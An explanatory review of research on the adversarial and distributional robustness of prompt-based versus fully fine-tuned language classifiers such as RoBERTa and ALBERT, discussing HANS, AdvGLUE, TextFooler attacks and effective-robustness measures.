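The hundred copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained on all of MNLI often predicted that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested whether few-shot training with a plain prompt avoids this shortcut. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, they trained RoBERTa-large with K from 16 to 512.

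They tested each model on ordinary data and on a matching set in which word overlap is misleading for some pairs and gives the right answer for others. The matching set for MNLI was HANS. For QQP it was PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Who pays for Hillary's campaigning for Obama?" and the same question with the names swapped. For SNLI, an older dataset with the same three labels as MNLI, it was the Scramble Test, which contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman."

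| RoBERTa (large) | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, K = 512 | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt, K = 512, weights held near their old values | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| New classification layer, K = 512 | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

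Training raised in-domain scores by 33 to 47 points and lowered all three scores on the misleading sets. The untrained model scored higher on HANS than on MNLI mostly because guessing alone gets 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI. Its accuracy corrected for guessing was about 27% on MNLI and 25% on HANS. After training on 512 examples per class, the corrected figures were 76% and 10%.

The breakdown of HANS results shows the shortcut forming. As K grew, accuracy on pairs with rearranged words rose to 100% when the first sentence entailed the second, but median accuracy fell below 10% when it didn't. The shortcut rarely fails in MNLI, so extra examples mostly reinforce it.

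More examples normally mean more training steps, so Utama and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained on 32 examples per class for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per class for up to about ten. In both cases, accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs fell early and then changed little. After the same number of steps, the model trained on 32 examples per class still did better on HANS than the one trained on 512. The number of examples therefore seems to matter more than the length of training.

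Increasing model size did little to improve robustness. After training at K = 512, both sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa scored 50% on HANS, and the large RoBERTa scored only 55%, although their MNLI scores ranged from 63% to 84%.

The effects of K on HANS and AdvGLUE conflict less than they may seem to. HANS isolates one shortcut, whereas more training probably makes some of the attacks in AdvGLUE easier to withstand. That would fit LM-BFF's accuracy on MNLI, which rises slowly with K under attack but much faster in-domain. The table also gives no sign that the prompt causes the loss, since the model with a new classification layer did slightly worse on every set.

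### Changing how the model trains

The third row of the table comes from a remedy. Utama and colleagues reasoned that training overwrites useful knowledge from pretraining, so they penalised the model for moving its weights. Let θ be the current weights and θ* their pretrained values. Training then minimises

α · task loss + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α grows during training so that the task counts for more towards the end. This recovered 5 to 8 points on the misleading sets and cost at most 1.6 points in-domain. The benefit was largest at around 32 examples per class. A developer choosing by in-domain accuracy would have rejected the remedy on all three tasks.

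Another approach is to train on altered inputs. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) shift the vectors that represent the input words slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then train on the shifted vectors. They mainly combine this with methods that update few weights, such as LoRA, which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights.

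On a small sample of questions from bank customers, the method raised LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 points on ordinary text and by 17 to 19 points on text with replaced, deleted or swapped words. It raised full fine-tuning's accuracy by about 1 point on both. LoRA's gain was larger on ordinary text, so the gap between the two kinds of text widened. Most of the benefit came from learning the task better rather than from resisting word changes.

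A variant that also trains on the most damaging single-character edit had an effect more specific to robustness. Cohen and colleagues tested it with 1,000 training examples on a task of naming the relation between two words. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed at about 90%, but accuracy rose from 60.7% to 65.1% on text with a deleted letter and from 56.8% to 62.8% on text with two swapped letters. The test edits were random, so edits chosen to cause errors would probably lower accuracy further.

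### Why unlabelled text might help

To support their view that unlabelled text explains iPET's smaller loss, Nookala and colleagues cite a result on images by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. That paper starts from the observation that an attack succeeds only if the model was already wrong or the attacker can change its answer. Hence

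adversarial error ≤ ordinary error + share of inputs whose answer an attacker can change.

The last term doesn't depend on the correct label, so a developer can reduce it with unlabelled data. It is also often the larger term. For example, one well-known image classifier trained to resist attacks correctly classified 87% of ordinary pictures but only 46% of attacked ones.

Uesato and colleagues first trained a classifier on 4,000 labelled pictures and used it to label 32,000 more. They then trained a second network on attacked versions of all these pictures, partly using the guessed labels. Its accuracy under attack was 54.1%, against 32.5% for the best method using only the 4,000 labelled pictures and 55.5% when all the labels were real. Even when 48% of the guessed labels were wrong, a version of the method still beat training without the extra pictures by 6 points.

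This is weak support for iPET, which never trains on attacked text. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) found that adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures made a model robust only when the training method was designed to keep its answers stable under attack. That method gave 89.7% accuracy in-domain and 62.5% under attack. Ordinary training on guessed labels, as in iPET, gave 96.4% and 0% with the same pictures.

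The attacks in those experiments shift every pixel and use the model's own gradients, so they are far more severe than AdvGLUE's prepared sentences. Plain pseudo-labelling could still help against AdvGLUE by showing the model more phrasings. But extra text can't fully explain iPET's 6.8-point lead over LM-BFF, because PET uses no unlabelled text and still leads LM-BFF by 5.9 points.

### Why several prompts might help

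An attack that exploits how one of PET's models reacts to a particular word may not affect the other models, so they can outweigh that model's mistake.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that, on a given attacked text, the margins of M models vary around a common mean with variance σ², and that any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

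σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M).

With four models, averaging cuts the variance to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 85% if ρ = 0.8. Averaging also helps only when the mean margin is positive, because if the attack has pushed the typical model to the wrong answer, averaging produces that answer more consistently.

AdvGLUE is a hard test for this approach, since most of its machine-made examples had to fool three surrogate models at once. Different prompts can also lead to the same mistakes. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa with four prompts for MNLI, and all four models scored between 53% and 56% on HANS. Averaging the predictions of models that share the word-overlap shortcut wouldn't remove it.

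LM-BFF also averages predictions over different sets of demonstrations, but the predictions come from a single trained model with one template, so their errors are probably more alike than PET's. PET omits demonstrations and trains for a quarter as many steps as LM-BFF. The word-overlap shortcut was found to form early and then change little, so the number of steps is a less likely explanation, at least for that shortcut. The effect of demonstrations has not been tested, and PET's published scores may not come from combined answers.

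## Why do other experiments find prompt-based training more robust?

The other experiments mostly compare something different. The 2023 study compared prompt-based training on a few examples with training a new classification layer on a full dataset. The main experiment in favour of prompts gave both methods the same data, but much of the advantage it found seems to come from removing a large, randomly initialised layer and averaging over several templates. A single prompt did little better under attack than a small new layer.

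### Prompts and new layers trained on the same data

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of fine-tuning the smaller RoBERTa on full training sets. One adds the usual new classification layer. The other trains the model to fill in a blank, using four templates per task and no demonstrations. For yes/no questions about a passage, the templates were "Answer to the question is \_\_\_\_", "I think \_\_\_\_", "The answer is \_\_\_\_" and a bare blank, and the answer words were "true" and "false". The average of the scores from the four templates determines the label.

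They then ran live attacks on 1,000 test items per task and averaged the results over three random seeds. TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK replaced words, and a fourth program misspelled them. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in news articles and 10% in the other texts. The table shows percent accuracy on SST-2, AG News (news articles on four topics) and BoolQ (the yes/no questions).

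| Task and method | In-domain | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, new layer | 93.6 | 40.2 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 45.2 |
| SST-2, prompts | 93.9 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 78.1 | 50.5 |
| AG News, new layer | 94.5 | 42.9 | 61.8 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| AG News, prompts | 94.3 | 51.5 | 68.7 | 85.3 | 82.7 |
| BoolQ, new layer | 80.6 | 28.2 | 38.3 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| BoolQ, prompts | 82.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 61.5 | 51.6 |

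In-domain accuracy differs by at most 1.4 points between the two methods, but accuracy under TextFooler differs by 7 to 15 points. Prompting leads in all twelve comparisons under attack, by 8 points on average. Because the in-domain scores are so close, the choice of loss measure can't reverse the result here, although it can in the 2023 study.

Prompting also led on two further tasks, by an average of 10 points on 14-way topic classification and 6 points on paraphrase detection. With the smaller BERT, it led by 6 points on average and again won all twelve comparisons. With GPT-2, prompting raised BoolQ accuracy under TextFooler from 20.2% to 28.7%, but it also raised in-domain accuracy from 61.0% to 72.5%, so that comparison is weaker evidence about robustness alone.

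Raman and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which shifts the input vectors during training in a direction that hurts the model's predictions. Combined with prompts, it raised accuracy on AG News under TextFooler to 62.7%. Across the seven training methods they compared on that task, in-domain accuracy ranged only from 94.1% to 94.5%, too narrow a range for a developer to tell the methods apart, while accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 42.9% to 62.7%.

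### Smaller training sets

Raman and colleagues trained on random subsets, from 0.05% to 10% of the training set, to see whether the advantage depends on having plenty of data. On AG News, the smallest subset has 60 articles, or about 15 per topic. The model with a new layer could hardly learn the task from these, while the prompted model did well. On BoolQ, the model with a new layer did no better than guessing even with 200 examples.

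Prompted models were more robust throughout this range. When trained on 5% of AG News, about 6,000 articles, they were roughly as robust as models with the new layer trained on the full training set.

Some of that lead could reflect higher in-domain accuracy, so they plotted accuracy under attack against in-domain accuracy. At the same in-domain accuracy, the prompted models were more accurate under attack on both BoolQ and AG News. This is a simpler version of the effective-robustness comparison, without a fitted line, but it still shows that the same in-domain accuracy predicts different accuracy under attack for the two methods.

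### The large random layer

RoBERTa's usual classification head has two layers. A dense layer turns the classification token's 768 numbers into 768 new ones, using about 590,000 weights. An output layer then turns those into one score per label, using only 1,536 weights for a two-label task. The weights in both layers start out random. Raman and colleagues suspected that training through so many random weights distorts what the network learned in pretraining.

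They tested this by changing one part at a time. In some versions, they dropped the dense layer. In others, they fitted the output layer with the pretrained network fixed, then fine-tuned everything, so that the output layer was no longer random when the pretrained weights began to change. In another version, they dropped both new layers and read the probabilities of the answer words at the classification token instead of at a blank.

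| Version of RoBERTa | BoolQ in-domain | BoolQ, TextFooler | AG News in-domain | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dense and output layers | 80.6 | 28.2 | 94.5 | 42.9 |
| The same, output layer fitted first | 81.3 | 33.9 | 94.5 | 44.2 |
| New output layer only | 81.3 | 37.4 | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| New output layer only, fitted first | 81.6 | 37.5 | 94.5 | 46.5 |
| Answer words read at the classification token | 82.4 | 36.5 | 94.7 | 47.2 |
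| One template | 81.9 | 35.9 | 94.6 | 48.6 |
| Four templates | 82.0 | 42.9 | 94.3 | 51.5 |

Without any prompt, dropping the dense layer raises accuracy under TextFooler by 9 points on BoolQ and 4 points on AG News. Fitting the output layer first helps a little, but only when the dense layer is kept. The paper's text reports a gain of over 10% from this, but its table shows gains of only 1 to 6 points across the two tasks and two attacks.

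The table also shows that a single prompt adds little once the dense layer is gone. On BoolQ, the one-template row uses "I think \_\_\_\_", the weakest of the four templates. Individually, the templates score between 35.9% and 38.5% under TextFooler, with a mean of 37.2%, compared with 37.4% for a new output layer without a prompt. On AG News, one template leads the output layer by 2 points, which is about as much as results vary between seeds.

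Averaging over templates accounts for most of the rest on BoolQ. Accuracy under TextFooler rises from 35.9% with one template to 37.4% with two, 40.8% with three and 42.9% with four. That is a gain of 7 points, or 4.4 points when measured from the best single template. The rise is less regular on AG News, where three templates do no better than one. Predictions take about 1.5 times as long with four templates as with one.

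The BERT results fit this reading. BERT's classification layer in these experiments had no random dense layer, yet prompting with four templates still led by 6 points, so removing such a layer can't explain the lead. Averaging is a likely source, although Raman and colleagues didn't report BERT's scores with a single template.

The prompted models also trained on batches of 8 texts, while the new-layer models trained on batches of 32. The prompted models therefore updated their weights four times as often per pass through the data, which may have affected the result in either direction.

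### Does it help to keep the task from pretraining?

Raman and colleagues' other explanation is that the network already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so prompt-based training requires less adaptation. To test this, they repeated the experiment with a RoBERTa that started with random weights, and the prompted model lost its advantage. Under TextFooler, it scored 11.7% on BoolQ and 12.2% on AG News, while the new-layer model scored 14.8% and 13.4%.

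The advantage therefore depends on pretraining, but this test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict the result. If random layers do harm by distorting pretrained knowledge, they can't do that harm in a network that has no pretrained knowledge.

The version that reads answer words at the classification token uses the pretrained output step but has no blank to fill, and it does about as well as a single template. This suggests that avoiding a large, randomly initialized layer matters more than posing the task as filling in a blank.

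The meaning of the prompt doesn't explain the gain either. When Raman and colleagues used "jack" and "john" as the answer words for BoolQ, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.1%, compared with 42.9% for "true" and "false". Vocabulary entries that don't stand for any word gave 41.2%. The nonsense template "Ruby emerald \_\_\_\_" scored 36.8%, similar to the sensible templates. With a full training set, the model can learn what any answer word stands for, but Gao and colleagues found that with 16 examples per class, badly chosen words noticeably lower in-domain accuracy.

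The models without pretraining also show that a small difference in in-domain accuracy can accompany a large difference in robustness. On AG News, pretraining raised the new-layer model's in-domain accuracy by 5 points, from 89.5% to 94.5%, but raised its accuracy under TextFooler by almost 30 points.

### Does fine-tuning erase robust knowledge?

Both explanations assume that pretraining gives a model knowledge that helps it withstand attacks, and that fine-tuning can damage this knowledge. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy for this forgetting in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* They found that BERT's weights moved steadily further from their pretrained values during adversarial training on film reviews.

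Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model for reference. Let T be the vector that the frozen copy computes for a text, S the vector from the model in training, and Y the label. RIFT tries to maximise

I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. I(S; Y) is large when S is enough to predict the label, which is the ordinary aim of training. I(S; T | Y) is large when S also keeps information from pretraining that the label alone doesn't supply. In practice, the program takes a group of texts with the same label, computes S from an attacked version of each text and T from the original, and trains the model so that each S matches its own T better than the others.

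Dong and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and SNLI's sentence pairs, using two word-replacement attacks. Their method, RIFT, adds a term to adversarial training to preserve pretrained knowledge. It beat the same training without that term in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 3 points. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy under GeneticAttack rose from 74.8% to 77.2%, while in-domain accuracy went from 78.1% to 78.3%. Keeping pretrained knowledge seems to help, but adversarial training itself helped far more, since ordinary fine-tuning scored only 38.1% under that attack.

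These results support Raman and colleagues only indirectly, because the models were all trained on attacked text. Dong and colleagues say that ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting than training on attacked text does.

The distance a model's weights move in training is also a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten. In six of Dong and colleagues' eight comparisons, penalizing this movement lowered accuracy under attack, although a similar penalty had helped on HANS. The more they emphasized robustness in training, the further the model moved from its starting point.

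Freezing weights gives mixed results too. Utama and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of RoBERTa-large during prompt-based training on 512 examples per class. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 61.6% on HANS but fell from 50.1% to 45.3% on the Scramble Test, and in-domain accuracy fell on all three tasks. Turbal and colleagues trained three larger models with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Average attack success rates were 49% to 56% against these models, compared with 41% to 49% against their seven fully fine-tuned models. This shows that preserving the pretrained weights isn't enough to make a model robust, but not that LoRA does harm, because the LoRA models also differ from the fully fine-tuned ones in size and design.

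### How many of the live attacks were valid?

To check whether their attacks had changed the correct labels, Raman and colleagues showed 250 BoolQ items to graduate students in machine learning. Of these, 167 were successful TextFooler attacks on a prompted model that had also been adversarially trained, and 83 were unaltered. The students answered 85% of the unaltered items correctly and 74% of the attacked ones. They suspected tampering in 29% of the attacked items and 6% of the unaltered ones.

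The fall of 11 points gives a rough estimate of how many attacks were invalid. Suppose that an attack reverses the correct answer in a share s of cases and otherwise leaves the question as easy as before. Because the questions have only two answers, a student who reads a reversed item correctly is marked wrong. Then

0.85 · (1 − s) + 0.15 · s = 0.74,

which gives s ≈ 0.16. About one successful attack in six would be invalid. The sample is small, and the fall of 11 points has a margin of error of about 10, so the true share could be close to zero or nearly twice as high. Some of the fall may also come from text that became harder to read without changing its answer.

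Raman and colleagues conclude that prompted models are more robust than their scores suggest. But discounting invalid attacks would also raise the scores of the models with a new layer, and by more, because they lost more items to attacks. If 16% of the successful attacks on both BoolQ models were invalid, the gap under TextFooler would shrink from 14.7 points to about 12.6. The gap would close completely only if about 40% of the successful attacks on the new-layer model were invalid. The students saw no attacks on that model, so its share of invalid attacks is unknown, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

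### Changing the prompt instead of the text

A prompt might also introduce a weakness if the model depends on its exact wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) compared prompt-based fine-tuning, using a single handwritten template, with AutoPrompt, which keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for words to put in the prompt, often producing strings that look like nonsense. Both methods used RoBERTa-large and 200 training examples. The paper tested them on MNLI and on CommitmentBank, a smaller three-way task of the same kind.

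The other experiments changed either the prompt or the input. To change the prompt, they shuffled its words and punctuation after training. To change the input, two people edited the second sentence of 100 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence mentions the Withers' eldest boy, and the second contradicts it by saying that they only had daughters. Changing the second sentence to say that they did not have sons keeps the contradiction, whereas changing it to say that they had a boy makes it follow from the first.

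| Change | CommitmentBank, AutoPrompt | CommitmentBank, handwritten | MNLI, AutoPrompt | MNLI, handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt shuffled | 68.3 → 54.2 | 95.1 → 92.7 | 37.7 → 34.3 | 65.5 → 59.3 |
| Input edited, same label | 54.5 → 55.5 | 95.5 → 93.0 | 40.5 → 43.2 | 71.0 → 66.7 |
| Input edited, new label | 54.5 → 42.3 | 95.5 → 41.8 | 40.5 → 39.4 | 71.0 → 61.2 |

The edits that keep the label are the most similar to adversarial text, and the handwritten prompt lost only 3% to 6% of its accuracy on them. But this is a mild test, because nobody searched for edits that would cause errors. The edits that change the label test for the opposite failure, where a model's prediction stays the same even though the meaning has changed. On CommitmentBank, the fine-tuned model made this error often enough to lose more than half of its accuracy.

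Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt is more robust to edited inputs than the handwritten prompt. AutoPrompt loses less accuracy, but on MNLI it started only a few points above the 33% expected from guessing, so it had little to lose. Classic few-shot fine-tuning looks misleadingly robust by relative drop for the same reason.

Shuffling the handwritten prompt lowered the MNLI score by 6 points, and removing its three symbols and leaving only the blank lowered it by 13. Raman and colleagues' nonsense template didn't cause such a drop because they trained the model with it. A template's wording matters little if it stays the same from training to use. Someone who can edit only a review or a question can't exploit the model's sensitivity to template changes, because the developer controls the template.

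### Reconciling the results

LM-BFF, the plain prompt-based method in the 2023 study, lost a slightly larger share of its accuracy than full fine-tuning did. Raman and colleagues' experiments differ from that comparison in almost every way.

| | LM-BFF in the 2023 study | Prompting in Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | a new layer trained on the full dataset | a new layer trained on the same data |
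| Training data | 64 examples per class | full datasets, and subsets down to 60 examples |
| Templates | one | four, averaged |
| Demonstrations | yes | no |
| Pretrained model | mainly ALBERT | RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2 |
| Adversarial examples | AdvGLUE, a fixed test set | live attacks on each model |
| Changes to the text | words, spelling, whole sentences, distractions, human-written items | words and spelling |

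The main results don't contradict each other. In Raman and colleagues' experiments, a prompted model needed about 6,000 news articles to match the robustness of a model with a new layer trained on all of AG News. At 64 examples per class, the prompted model would have had only 256 articles, so their results give no reason to expect LM-BFF to match full fine-tuning with so few examples.

The closest equivalent in the 2023 study is the comparison of LM-BFF with classic few-shot fine-tuning, since both used 64 examples per class. They nearly tied under attack. Nookala and colleagues describe the classic method's new layer as a softmax classifier, which turns scores into probabilities, placed directly on the classification token's vector. If the classic method added no large random layer, a near-tie with a single prompt is roughly what one would expect from Raman and colleagues' tests.

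At equal in-domain accuracy, Raman and colleagues' prompted models did better under attack than the models with a new layer. This still conflicts with the LM-BFF result, where LM-BFF only tied with classic few-shot fine-tuning under attack despite much higher in-domain accuracy. The classic model performed close to chance, which explains part of the conflict, but other differences may contribute.

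The amount of training data is an unlikely cause, because Raman and colleagues found prompt-based training more robust from the smallest subsets to the full datasets. AdvGLUE's filter is also unlikely, because it disadvantages models with new classification layers, so if it favours either method, it should favour LM-BFF. The range of attacks is harder to rule out, since AdvGLUE includes rephrased sentences, distractions and human-written items that Raman and colleagues didn't try. Scores for each type of attack would help test this explanation, but Nookala and colleagues report only totals.

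The choice of pretrained model probably matters. When Nookala and colleagues ran LM-BFF on RoBERTa-large, accuracy under attack on SST-2 and MNLI was within 3 points of what other teams reported for the same model after full fine-tuning. LM-BFF did badly with ALBERT, which Raman and colleagues didn't test.

The number of templates may also matter. PET, which uses four, beat LM-BFF by 5.9 points under attack, which is close to the gain Raman and colleagues got on BoolQ by averaging over four templates. But PET's published scores may not come from averaging. Using a single template also can't be the full explanation, because one template was enough to beat RoBERTa's usual classification layer by 8 points on BoolQ and 6 on AG News.

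Neither study tested the effect of demonstrations, the worked examples included in a model's input. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found that an attacker can change a model's answers by altering the demonstrations, and that adding more of them can make the model more vulnerable. AdvGLUE alters only the text to be classified, so LM-BFF's demonstrations stayed intact. They could still reduce robustness if the model learns to label a text by comparing it with them, because a few changed words might make the text look more like a demonstration with the wrong label.

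## Does in-domain accuracy predict better when the new text is natural rather than adversarial?

In-domain accuracy usually predicts accuracy on text from a new source better than it predicts accuracy on text built to mislead a model. On mild natural shifts the relationship is often nearly linear, but on harsher shifts it can become nonlinear or disappear. Few-shot prompting also appears to do better on natural shifts than on AdvGLUE. Nookala and colleagues attribute this difference to AdvGLUE's adversarial design, but that explains only part of the evidence.

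### The accuracy line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on data from the training source against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models when the new data was a re-collected version of the original photograph test set, and 98.4% among 162 models when it was satellite images taken in later years.

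The lines are this straight only after both axes are rescaled. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues replace each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This has much the same effect as the logarithmic scale used for effective robustness.

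Suppose a shift lowers every model's rescaled accuracy by 0.5. Four models would then score as follows.

| In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on new data | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 21% |
| 90% | 78% | 13% |
| 95% | 87% | 8% |
| 99% | 97% | 2% |

All four models lie exactly on one line, so in-domain accuracy perfectly predicts their accuracy on the new data. Yet their relative drops in accuracy range from 2% to 21%. Relative drop can therefore make a few-shot model look fragile even when it does as well as its in-domain accuracy predicts. Accuracy from guessing biases the measure in the opposite direction, so the net bias varies from case to case.

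Miller and colleagues also trained models on between 1% and 80% of one image dataset. Training on less data lowered accuracy on both the original and the new test images, but the relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same. If the same holds for text, training on few examples should not by itself change effective robustness.

However, accuracy on natural new data doesn't always rise linearly with in-domain accuracy. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy at spotting tumours scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue samples from a new hospital.

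### Question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text, using over 350 models and 16 datasets. The in-domain dataset was SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The other 15 include questions about news articles, Amazon reviews, medical papers and school exams. They scored the models by F1, which here measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

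Nearly all the fine-tuned models followed the same trend. Models with similar SQuAD scores did about equally well on the new text, regardless of their network type, their size, or whether training updated all their weights or only a few. Two training methods designed for robustness, including FreeLB, didn't lift models above the trend.

Models given only the question and passage (zero-shot), models using in-context learning, and models fine-tuned on a few examples with a prompt all scored above the trend for full fine-tuning. Classic few-shot fine-tuning, which adds a new layer to mark the answer, stayed close to that trend, so a small training set isn't enough to produce the advantage. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that generating the answer with existing weights preserves some of the robustness the model had before fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their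 results under attack.

The advantage shrinks as training data grows. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of examples for prompted GPT-type models from 16 to 1,024, the SQuAD score rose and average effective robustness fell. The models may still have improved on the other datasets, because effective robustness also falls when performance there improves by less than the higher SQuAD score predicts.

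A model above the trend isn't necessarily the best choice. The best fully fine-tuned model did about as well on the new datasets as the best model using in-context learning, and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD.

Results on some datasets also differ from the averages. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage, except for two of the larger ones. On DROP, whose questions require reasoning over a passage, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after their F1 on SQuAD passed about 70.

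### Inference and sentiment

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that need fewer examples to reach a given in-domain accuracy also do better on new data. They used 14 datasets for natural language inference, sentiment and question answering. To compare methods at equal in-domain accuracy, they trained models with each method on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results.

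With the smaller BERT, prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust on average than fine-tuning with a new layer, but only when training data was scarce. The benefit disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for sentiment. Some individual test sets showed no benefit. When models were trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompting reduced the number of examples needed but didn't improve robustness.

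The other two changes they tried gave equally uneven results:

- Larger models needed fewer examples in all three tasks but were more robust on average only in sentiment. Even there, larger models trained on SST-2's single sentences were less robust on IMDb's much longer film reviews.
- Pretraining on more text improved average robustness in inference and sentiment, but not in question answering.

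Zero-shot models did no better than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. In question answering, Awadalla and colleagues had found that zero-shot models were well above the trend for fine-tuning, so avoiding in-domain examples doesn't always help.

This paper found that, at equal in-domain accuracy, prompt-based few-shot training produced more robust models on average than full fine-tuning, but only with small training sets. With larger ones, there was practically no difference between the two methods. Nookala and colleagues cite the paper more broadly, as showing that prompt-based few-shot training produces more robust models than full fine-tuning. Awadalla and colleagues cite it for almost the opposite point, that few-shot fine-tuned models have no additional robustness.

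The main few-shot models in the 2023 study were trained on 128 SST-2 examples. With that few examples, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that prompting helps little or not at all on sentiment tasks, even when the new text is natural.

### Do adversarial examples explain the disagreement?

Nookala and colleagues argue that the earlier findings don't apply to their experiments because adversarial examples are designed to exploit a model's weaknesses, but the studies also differ in other ways.

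| | Awadalla and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Nookala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed text | 15 question-answering datasets | inference and sentiment from other sources | AdvGLUE |
| Models used for few-shot prompting | several, including GPT types | BERT (base) | mainly ALBERT |
| Few-shot prompting compared with | new-layer models with equal in-domain scores | new-layer models with equal in-domain accuracy | a new layer trained on the full dataset |
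| Measure | effective robustness | effective robustness | relative drop |
| Result for few-shot prompting | more robust | more robust on average with very little data | 36.9% drop, against 35.3% |

Applying the interpolation method to the ALBERT results gives a rough test of the difference in measure. Classic few-shot fine-tuning averages 66.7% in-domain and 50.9% under attack, and full fine-tuning averages 91.7% and 59.3%. A straight line between these two points gives the expected adversarial accuracy of a new-layer model at any in-domain accuracy in that range. LM-BFF's in-domain accuracy is 81.4%, so its expected adversarial accuracy is 55.8%, but it scored 51.3%, 4.5 points lower. iPET and PET scored 2 to 3 points higher than expected.

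Plain prompting therefore still does badly by the measure used for natural shifts, and rescaling the axes changes these gaps by less than a point. This rough check suggests that the choice of measure isn't the main reason for the disagreement, but the baseline has only two data points and the adversarial scores probably come from different examples.

The adversarial design alone doesn't explain why AdvGLUE hurt prompting either. If it did, Raman and colleagues' live attacks should have hurt prompting at least as much, yet prompted models were more robust at equal in-domain accuracy. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the pretrained model, the type of attack and the details of LM-BFF, such as its demonstrations.

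### The same models on both kinds of text

It is fairer to compare the same models on natural and adversarial text, and the 2023 study allows this on a small scale because MNLI's mismatched set is a natural shift. All five training methods scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher on the mismatched pairs than on the matched ones, and they ranked in the same order on both. LM-BFF, iPET and PET were within 2.1 points of each other on matched pairs and within 2.6 points on mismatched pairs, but their scores spanned 13.2 points on adversarial versions of the matched pairs.

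This natural shift is very mild, but more varied tests support the same conclusion. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used prompts and LoRA to fine-tune seven OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They then tested the models on inference data from several other sources. They don't report how well in-domain accuracy predicts each test score across the seven models, but the correlations can be calculated from their published averages.

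| Test set | How it was made | Trained on MNLI | Trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI or MNLI (whichever was not used for training) | ordinary inference data | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| RTE | ordinary inference data | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SciTail | school science questions | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| HANS | templates that expose shortcuts | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| ANLI | written to fool models | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| WNLI | hand-made pronoun puzzles | 0.13 | 0.19 |
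| PAWS | sentence pairs with words swapped | −0.15 | 0.03 |

In-domain accuracy predicts accuracy very well on the ordinary inference sets but poorly on most of the sets built to be difficult. The comparison includes only seven models, and many of their scores on the difficult sets are close to the 50% expected from guessing, which leaves little variation to predict. But low scores don't fully explain the poor prediction. After training on SNLI, the largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS and the largest OPT model scored 49.7%, although both scored at least 96% in-domain. On SciTail, the OPT model scored 16 points higher than the OLMo2 model.

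One likely reason is that different natural sources share the same shortcuts. In both MNLI and SNLI, most sentence pairs with many words in common are labeled "entailment". A model that relies on word overlap will therefore do well on either dataset after training on the other, but not on HANS. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used an automated search to confirm that BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap, and also on negation words. Reducing this reliance raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

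This supports part of Nookala and colleagues' explanation. In-domain accuracy is a worse guide when the new text is deliberately designed to be adversarial, but that design should affect every model that has learned the shortcut, whether or not the model was prompted.

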